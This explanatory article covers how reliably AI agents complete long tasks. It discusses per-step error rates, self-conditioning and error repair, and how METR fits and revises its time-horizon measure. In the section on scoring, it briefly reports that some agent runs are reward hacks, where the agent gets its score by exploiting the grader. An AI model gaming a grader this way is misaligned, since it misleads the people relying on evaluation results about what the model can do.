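Thinking models, usually trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct results, write out their reasoning before each reply. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in their history, even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two causes. Reinforcement learning may weaken the tendency to continue patterns in the context, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh on each turn.

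Other remedies helped less. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not stop self-conditioning. Telling models to recheck the total each turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled the context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models made mistakes while rechecking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked well because the last reply in a running total contains everything the model needs. This method is less suited to tasks that depend on much earlier turns.

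Later work suggests that thinking does not fix the problem in every setting. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu et al., 2026) gave 11 reasoning models failed attempts at a problem, asked them to check each attempt, and then had them solve the problem. On 13 problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, one failed attempt cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 54.8% to 31.3% and GPT-5's from 87.5% to 81.7%. These failed attempts came from a few chosen models and were at the same problem the model then had to solve, whereas the wrong totals in the dictionary task came from earlier turns. A model may be able to ignore an earlier wrong total but still follow a wrong argument it is shown.

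Deleting old reasoning can also hurt performance. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, which turns a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier results. The model could do this when its reasoning stayed in the context but mostly failed when the software removed it. Putting the same words into the visible reply didn't help, so the model seems to rely on having its reasoning in the format it was trained to use.

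The MD5 results also depend on which runs count. On the better of two hosting services, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs produced no answer because the model looped, the model stopped early, or the researchers aborted the run during development. If all of those count as failures, the completion rate is 20%. Under the pⁿ model, the 62% and 20% rates imply step accuracies of about 99.75% and 99.2%, respectively. At a step accuracy of 99%, the model predicts that about 14% of runs will succeed.

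### How many steps in a single turn

In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues sent many words at once and searched for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than about six words. The thinking models of 2025 handled much longer lists. The last column below shows the error rate per step, calculated from each result using the formula.

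| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All four models have an implied step accuracy above 99.8%, yet the longest list is 18 times the shortest. These lengths aren't comparable with Qwen3-32B's 15 turns, because the pass mark is stricter. With constant step accuracy, the length at 80% is about a third of the length at 50%. The implied error rates also reflect any corrections a model made while thinking. The lengths are approximate because cost limited the tests of leading models to 20 to 50 runs. For example, 16 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 56% to 94%.

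A list of numbers doesn't have to be added in order, so a future model might learn a shortcut that avoids most of the steps. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is harder to do in parallel. Models without written reasoning could not multiply even two matrices, and written reasoning again substantially increased the length of the chains that models could complete.

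### Different steps, different errors

The running total uses one kind of step, whereas Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested three. Serval gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records. For each one, the model had to number the record, process its contents and say whether the same code had appeared before, and each part was scored separately. Over 20 runs, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Processing errors stayed at around 0.4% per step. Its error rate for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

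That rise occurred partly because the questions got harder. Some duplicates repeated a record from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and those could only occur late in the run. Duplicates of records from 5 or 40 steps earlier were no harder to spot in the second half. But the model also wrongly flagged far more new records as duplicates later on. An overall step accuracy would have combined a part that never failed with one that got worse.

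Serval also tested whether the model would correct a wrong number. When Serval added 10 to the count in the model's history, the model continued from the false number in all 20 runs. When each later message included the correct count, the model returned to it in all 20 runs, typically after one step. Adding a block of irrelevant text before each record made the numbering fail at some point in every run.

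With outside correction, a system can complete tasks far longer than the formula predicts for one unaided model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes just over a million moves. The system gave each move to a separate agent, collected answers until one led by a set number of votes, and discarded replies that showed signs of trouble. Voting lowers the error rate at each step. For example, if three independent attempts each have a 1% error rate, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, which raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to more than 2,300.

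Independence is essential here. Sinha and colleagues found that voting barely helped Gemma3 on the running total, possibly because every attempt used the same flawed history. *LEAD* (2026) likewise reports that isolating the steps from each other improved reliability more than shortening the context did.

### What identical steps leave out

Sinha and colleagues say that improving on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. "Necessary" may be too strong for an agent with tools, which could write a short program to keep the total. The test is more relevant to repetitive work that needs judgement, such as checking forty receipts against a reimbursement policy.

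Real steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a task has 19 steps that an agent gets right 99.9% of the time and one that it gets right half the time. The agent completes 49% of runs, but it would complete 59% if every step had the same average accuracy of 97.4%. When steps are independent, unequal accuracies always give a lower completion rate than equal ones with the same average. The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty in this example because most failures happen at one step.

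Some evidence suggests that self-conditioning also occurs in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that a similar pattern appeared in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates cover only failed runs. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same tool-use task. After a call to a tool that most successful runs did not use, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. But an unusual call isn't necessarily an error, and a sensible alternative approach may take several such calls.

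The assumption that any error is fatal is the least realistic. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) identified 1,403 errors in computer and web tasks, of which agents repaired 725 without help, typically within two or three steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors on desktop tasks, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none, so some errors must have affected steps that the result did not depend on. Easier tasks probably make both repair and completion more likely, so the gap between those rates overstates the benefit of repair. Small models may repair a much smaller share of their errors. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B corrected only 18.7% of its erroneous steps on two tool-use benchmarks.

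*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a simple model with invented figures to illustrate how much repairing errors could matter. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs errors, about 10% of runs are still going after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, about 60% are.

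Unnoticed errors are harder to repair. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 619 failed runs on long computer tasks and restarted the agents from points after the decisive mistake. The mistakes had typically gone unnoticed for 17 steps. GPT-5.5 completed the task from 21.7% of these points and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%. None of the six models succeeded when restarted 25 steps after the mistake, when the screenshot showing it was no longer among the 20 that the agent could see. These rates understate recovery in ordinary use, because the sample contains only failed runs and so leaves out errors that agents had already repaired.

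## How METR builds a time horizon from pass/fail results

The running total had identical steps, so its length was easy to count. Most real tasks don't divide into equal steps, and METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) measures their length in human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that length is worth measuring because agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. METR scores every run as a pass or a fail, yet the time horizons it calculates from these results have risen fairly steadily since 2019.

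### Tasks and human times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from three suites. The shortest are the 66 in SWAA (software atomic actions), single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST and are software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program to do it. The remaining seven are difficult machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each with a fixed length of eight hours.

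To find the human times, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. This gives a single very slow attempt less influence than the ordinary average would. For example, if one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5.

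On HCAST and RE-Bench, the professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, so the human times leave out nearly half of the attempts at the longer tasks. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers had no timings to use and estimated the human time themselves.

The result also depends on which people METR times. In a separate experiment on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the code's maintainers. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises interpreting a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project.

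### From scores to passes and failures

Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. METR now uses six runs, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models. Programs grade the results. METR's staff then look for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent got its score by exploiting the grader, and rescore them where necessary.

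Many tasks, including everything in SWAA, can only be passed or failed. Others produce a continuous score, which Kwa and colleagues converted to a pass or fail using a pass mark meant to represent human performance. On HCAST, the pass mark is the target score the human professionals were trying to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of human runs lasting seven to nine hours. If these scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of these runs would fail.

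This conversion discards partial progress, and Kwa and colleagues checked whether that affected their results. OpenAI's o3 lay above the long-run trend with both continuous and pass/fail scores. The check is reassuring but limited, because tasks without a continuous score keep the same score under both methods.

### The fitted curve

METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to each agent's results:

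success probability = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t ÷ h is 1 and the probability of success is one half. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and b that best match the agent's passes and failures across all the tasks.

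The slope, b, determines how quickly the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall as tasks get longer. The odds equal (h ÷ t)ᵇ, so with b = 0.87, doubling the human time multiplies them by about 0.55. Kwa and colleagues write their formula with a logarithm but don't state its base, so anyone comparing slopes has to check the units. A slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time equals 0.6 ÷ ln(2), or about 0.87, per unit of natural logarithm, which is the figure the formula above uses.

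METR groups tasks that are close variants of each other into families. Each task gets a weight of one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of nine, each task has a weight of 1/3, so the family counts three times as much as a task with no variants. Without the weights, it would count nine times as much.

METR calculates its uncertainty ranges with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data. In each round, METR draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and fits the curve again. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This interval reflects chance in which tasks METR included, but it treats the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for noise in those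 times shifts the horizons much more than the doubling times.

The errors also tend to be correlated across agents. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks will raise every agent's measured horizon, so Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

### The 80% horizon

The same curve gives the human time at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. For the probability to be 0.8, (t ÷ h)ᵇ has to equal 1/4, which gives

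80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

With b = 0.87, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of b between about 1.0 and 0.77.

METR also found nearly the same doubling time for the 80% and 50% horizons, 204 and 207 days respectively. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope, b. The matching trends therefore mean that the slopes stayed much the same from one generation of models to the next.

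METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. With b = 0.87, it would be about one two-hundredth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have a 99% horizon of less than three minutes. Measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

### Why the horizon can rise smoothly

Suppose that an agent's horizon doubles with each generation while its slope stays at 0.87. The formula then predicts these results:

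| 50% horizon | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 14% | 12 minutes |
| 2 hours | 65% | 23% | 24 minutes |
| 4 hours | 77% | 35% | 49 minutes |
| 8 hours | 86% | 50% | 1.6 hours |
| 16 hours | 92% | 65% | 3.3 hours |

The completion rate on eight-hour tasks rises by 9 to 15 points per generation, with no sudden jump. This curve is much gentler than pⁿ, which would give a 0.4% completion rate on tasks eight times as long as the horizon.

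Every run behind these predictions would score 0 or 1. The horizon can still rise smoothly because the suite's tasks vary widely in length, and there are usually some that the agent passes about half the time. As the agent improves, its success rate rises on those tasks while it is still zero on much longer ones and already near 100% on much shorter ones.

A benchmark with only eight-hour tasks would have missed the early progress. Kwa and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, a horizon of 2 seconds. With the same slope as in the table, GPT-2 would pass an eight-hour task about once in 4,000 runs, and an agent with a horizon of 64 seconds would pass about once in 200. In 56 runs, eight at each of the seven RE-Bench tasks, both agents would probably score zero, although their horizons are five doublings apart. These figures are rough because METR fits a separate slope for each agent,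 but the floor effect would be severe with any slope near 0.87.

The averaging can also hide sharp differences between tasks. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at a given length therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't.

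An individual task could therefore go from never passed to always passed between one model and the next without disturbing the trend, as long as different tasks changed at different times. A smooth rise in the horizon is good evidence that agents are completing longer tasks at a steady pace, but much weaker evidence that they acquired each ability gradually.

The logistic curve is also an approximation. Kwa and colleagues describe the fit as fairly good but point out a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons with a more flexible curve.

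### Common misreadings

An agent can complete some tasks longer than its time horizon and fail some shorter ones. With a horizon of 110 minutes, o3 completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. In the table, an agent with a one-hour horizon fails a fifth of the 12-minute tasks.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent works on its own. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly. An agent could therefore complete an eight-hour task in an hour or two.

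METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work. Adding the long lists of numbers that Sinha and colleagues gave models would hardly count as a long task by that rule, since a team could split each list and combine the subtotals. METR considers a long task to be work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

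A two-hour horizon also doesn't apply to all two-hour work. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, though their performance on both improved at a similar rate. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

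### The first results, March 2025

METR published its first results in March 2025 and later added o3. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is between eleven and twelve doublings. Kwa and colleagues calculated the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

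METR also read a sample of failed runs to see what had changed. In 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. OpenAI's later o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures, but the number of runs that the agent abandoned too early rose from 8 to 16. The samples are small, and o1's failures were on harder tasks because it had passed more of the easy ones. Still, the results suggest that some of the growth in time horizon came from better recovery after errors.

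The growth rate depended on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suites. Part of the difference may come from the human time estimates. SWE-bench's annotators estimated how long an engineer who already knew the code would need. This may understate how long a contractor would take on the easier tasks, which would make the growth look faster.

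By extending the seven-month trend, Kwa and colleagues predicted that the horizon would pass one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

### Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, the organisation added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. It also moved its tests to Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute. METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models, including these six (in minutes, with 95% intervals):

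| Model | Original estimate | Time Horizon 1.1 | Original interval | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 2.5–10.3 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 4.0–16.1 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 28–94 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 48–165 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 68–281 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 110–1,268 | 170–729 |

Most of the changes came from the new tasks and from chance variation between runs, with a smaller effect from the new software. The older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, which made recent progress look faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The models had not changed, so the faster growth comes from measuring them on different tasks. METR considers the new suite an improvement but acknowledges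 that its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The doubling time over the full period from 2019 stayed at 196 days. That figure is a poor test of the new suite because METR didn't run the pre-2023 models on it but reused those models' old estimates.

### The ceiling at 16 hours

The new suite soon became too easy as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes this problem using Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the leading model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March Cotra thought that forecast was much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

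To find the task length at which an agent passes half the time, METR needs tasks the agent usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. When few tasks are hard for the agent, the results rule out a short horizon but fit many long ones almost equally well, so the upper end of the interval rises. Extra runs on the same tasks would do little to remove this ceiling effect. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it put a notice on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

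### The update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evaluations on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the new evaluations include more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

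The newest trend figures come from press coverage. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting a doubling time of about 3.6 months and that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the two recent figures from Time Horizon 1.1, so it would continue the recent trend. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that the original chart showed a doubling about every four months, but the original paper's figure was seven months. Four months is closer to the later estimate for models released since 2023.

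If the horizon is now about 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours in a little over seven months, about a year before the earliest date that Kwa and colleagues predicted. But Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are METR's estimates rather than measurements, so a horizon of a week depends heavily on how accurate those estimates are.

Performance on everyday work may also be much lower. Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam calculated time horizons for real tasks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind from internal data the companies had published. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. He found that figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, which implies horizons of about 5 and 11 hours.

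METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged whether the designs were good enough to use. None were, so every model would have scored zero on a pass/fail basis. The staff's ratings were more informative, rising from "clearly below the bar" for every model a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5.

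## How much the time-horizon results depend on the fitted curve

METR estimates an agent's time horizon by fitting a curve to its passes and failures on 228 tasks, and for the strongest agents the estimate depends heavily on the curve's shape. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry examined Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, 11 hours 59 minutes. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every run on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, and left the other results unchanged. The fitted horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

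### Why a better record lowers the horizon

The logistic curve has only two parameters, the horizon and the slope, so a single slope has to fit both easy and hard tasks. METR chooses the values that make the observed results most probable, and this method is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If an agent passes nine of ten runs at a task that takes a few minutes, that result is about 39 times less probable under a curve that predicts 99.9% success than under one that predicts 90%. An error of about the same size matters much less near the middle of the curve, where six passes in ten runs are only about 1.2 times less probable under a prediction of 50% than under one of 60%.

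Like other models, Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy for it. These failures make the fitted curve shallower than it would be without them. The shallower curve predicts more failures on short tasks, but it also falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

The horizons that Barry reports imply slopes of about 0.6 for the real data and 0.95 for the altered data, which give these predictions:

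| Human time | Predicted success, real data | Predicted success, short tasks all passed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 96% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 5.5 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 28% |

The two curves cross at about 5.5 hours. Beyond that point the altered data give lower predictions, although no result on a long task has changed. The 80% horizon, however, rises from about 70 minutes to just over two hours.

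The suite has no task over 30 hours, only two and a half times Opus 4.6's horizon, so it lacks the very long tasks whose results would normally limit how shallow the curve could be. Barry found that the same alteration did not substantially lower any other model's 50% horizon. An earlier note on limitations from METR (2026) describes the reverse case, in which getting better at hard tasks makes an agent's curve shallower and lowers its 80% horizon. METR had considered a more flexible curve but kept the logistic one, partly because it is easy to understand and because the 80% horizon began as a robustness check.

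An error in METR's analysis made this distortion worse until 3 March 2026. The fit included a regularisation penalty that pulled every slope towards zero, making every curve too shallow. Correcting the error lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty tended to shorten the horizons of the weakest models and lengthen those of the strongest, so it would have made growth look faster than it was. METR published the 89-day doubling time in *Time Horizon 1.1* before the correction.

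### Other curves, other tasks and noisy human times

Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting Opus 4.6's results. One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even a trivial task carried some chance of failure. Another minimised squared errors, which gives less weight to surprising failures on easy tasks. Others dropped the S-shaped formula and averaged the results of tasks of similar length. Estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

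Barry tested each curve by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and comparing its predictions with the results on the missing family. The most accurate was a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models. It implies a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, about 30% below the published figure. That accuracy is an average over many models, so Opus 4.6 could still have an unusually shallow slope.

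The choice of tasks mattered even more. Prompts and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are public, and a model could have seen them in training. Leaving those tasks out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, whose five remaining eight-hour tasks are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 passed 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

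Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Barry thinks the scores are legitimate because the model is especially good at this kind of optimisation problem. The pass mark may also have exaggerated the change, because a modest improvement in the underlying RE-Bench score can turn mostly failures into mostly passes if it crosses that mark.

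Estimates of how long tasks take humans add further uncertainty. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of METR's own estimates fall within a factor of four. The largest values in a noisy list tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably somewhat shorter than METR's figures. Capping every task's length at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

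Barry also used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds artificial noise to the human times, measures how far the horizon moves, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizon without noise. For Opus 4.6, this gave 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

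| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Human times adjusted for noise | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Even the lowest figure in the table is just inside METR's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The alternatives are all below the standard estimate, though most of the interval is above it. Barry still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

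These differences matter less for the trend than their size suggests. At the doubling times METR estimated in January, a 40% reduction in the horizon equals two or three months of progress. Such a reduction matters much more to someone deciding whether an agent can handle a full day's work.

### Whether the curve creates the trend

*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) argued that METR's logistic fit would produce steady exponential growth almost regardless of the data. It also argued that the most important results depended on too few tasks. The leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range.

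The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes even though it passed almost 60% of runs on tasks of one to two hours. The estimate was not higher because the model passed no runs on tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. That range contained six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model for such work because it could be misused. If so, the estimate partly reflects a specific weakness in cybersecurity.

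A METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity, replied that the trend does not come from the logistic curve. The employee tried a quick straight-line fit instead and still found exponential growth, though some of the fits were poor. Another commenter had estimated success at each length using only tasks of similar length, and found much the same trend with wider uncertainty. The logistic curve gives more precise estimates because it also uses results from much shorter and longer tasks, but that precision depends on the curve having the right shape. After these replies, the post's author leaned towards accepting that the choice of curve didn't matter for the trend.

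The employee's explanation was that METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of human time, while the models' overall scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. The range from one second to 30 hours contains about 17 doublings. If tasks were spaced evenly across those doublings and agents always found longer tasks harder, each gain of about six percentage points in accuracy would double the horizon. The real results are close to this. According to another comment on the post, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% across the suite and GPT-5 scored 70%, and Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long.

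The post showed that overall accuracy and a fixed slope are enough to reproduce the trend. That trend still depends on accuracy rising steadily, which was not guaranteed. If models had stopped improving for a year, the horizon would have stopped growing under any of these curves. Converting accuracy to task length mainly affects how large the progress looks, since the same year of results can appear as nine extra points of accuracy or a threefold increase in task length.

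The small number of tasks remains a problem, and one of the original paper's authors agreed in the comments that it was among the main reasons for caution. The post's concern about training also remains. METR has published short descriptions of its HCAST tasks, so a developer could train a model on similar problems, perhaps without intending to raise its horizon. Barry's comparison of public and private tasks would not detect such training, because it could improve scores on both.

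ErnestScribbler tested the trend against errors in the human times. In every variation of the analysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less stable:

- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%.
- Taking account of people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

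An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 would still shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about 3.5 to 5 months. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. Such an error could arise if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. The human times for long tasks would then be too short relative to those for shorter tasks, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

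A stable estimate of past growth doesn't determine future growth. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four growth trends that matched the existing results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### When ten times longer is only slightly harder

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models using item-response theory, a set of methods developed for exams. With the models as test-takers and the tasks as questions, these methods estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, rather than just counting successes. A task that only the strongest models complete is rated as difficult, and completing such tasks raises a model's estimated ability.

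Let p be the chance that a model passes a task, a the model's ability, d the task's difficulty, and b a slope shared by all models. The basic equation is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × d

A model therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task when a equals b × d. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how d depends on human time with a monotone spline, a curve of smoothly joined pieces that never slopes downwards. They also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and related tasks to resemble each other. Barry had also tried splines but fitted one to each model separately, whereas Nguyen and Fithian used every model's results to estimate the shape of a single shared curve.

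Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that interval, the time a task takes a person is of little use for predicting whether a model will pass it. It is therefore much easier for a model to raise its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This flat region could make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose difficulty rises by one unit with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only 0.2 units per doubling. If each model generation gains one unit of ability, the time horizon might go from 30 seconds to 1 minute, then to 2, 35 and 70 minutes. The roughly 17-fold jump comes from converting ability into human time, and a chart of ability would show a straight line.

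METR's published chart is smoother than this partly because METR assumes a straight-line relationship. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's horizons almost exactly matched their own ability estimates after rescaling, and were closer to those estimates than to the horizons from the new method. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability but less accurate about the length of task a model can complete half the time.

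Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted unseen results better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 era, and for most individual models the evidence was too weak to show a clear difference. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the method does little to settle Opus 4.6's horizon. They also warn that longer tasks could add new flat or steep regions to the curve, a possibility that applies to the longer tasks in METR's November 2026 evaluations.

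### Tasks that agents always pass or always fail

METR's data also include repeated runs by the same agent on the same task. Nguyen and Fithian call a set of these runs unanimous if the agent passed every time or failed every time, and 83% of the sets were unanimous. If the runs were independent and the logistic curve gave the right chance of success for each task, only about 60% would be, mostly on tasks that are very easy or very hard for the agent.

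The difference is clearest near an agent's horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each of six independent runs would pass all six or fail all six about 3% of the time. But in METR's tests, GPT-5 passed every run or failed every run on around two-thirds of the tasks close to its horizon.

An agent that passes a task six times out of six may not always succeed, since a true success rate of about 60% could still produce that result. But the overall pattern suggests that a task usually goes from almost never passed to almost always passed within a few model releases. One RE-Bench task, training a small language model to chat, went from 0% with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6. On a chart of that task alone, the ability would seem to appear suddenly, even though the average over the whole suite rises gradually.

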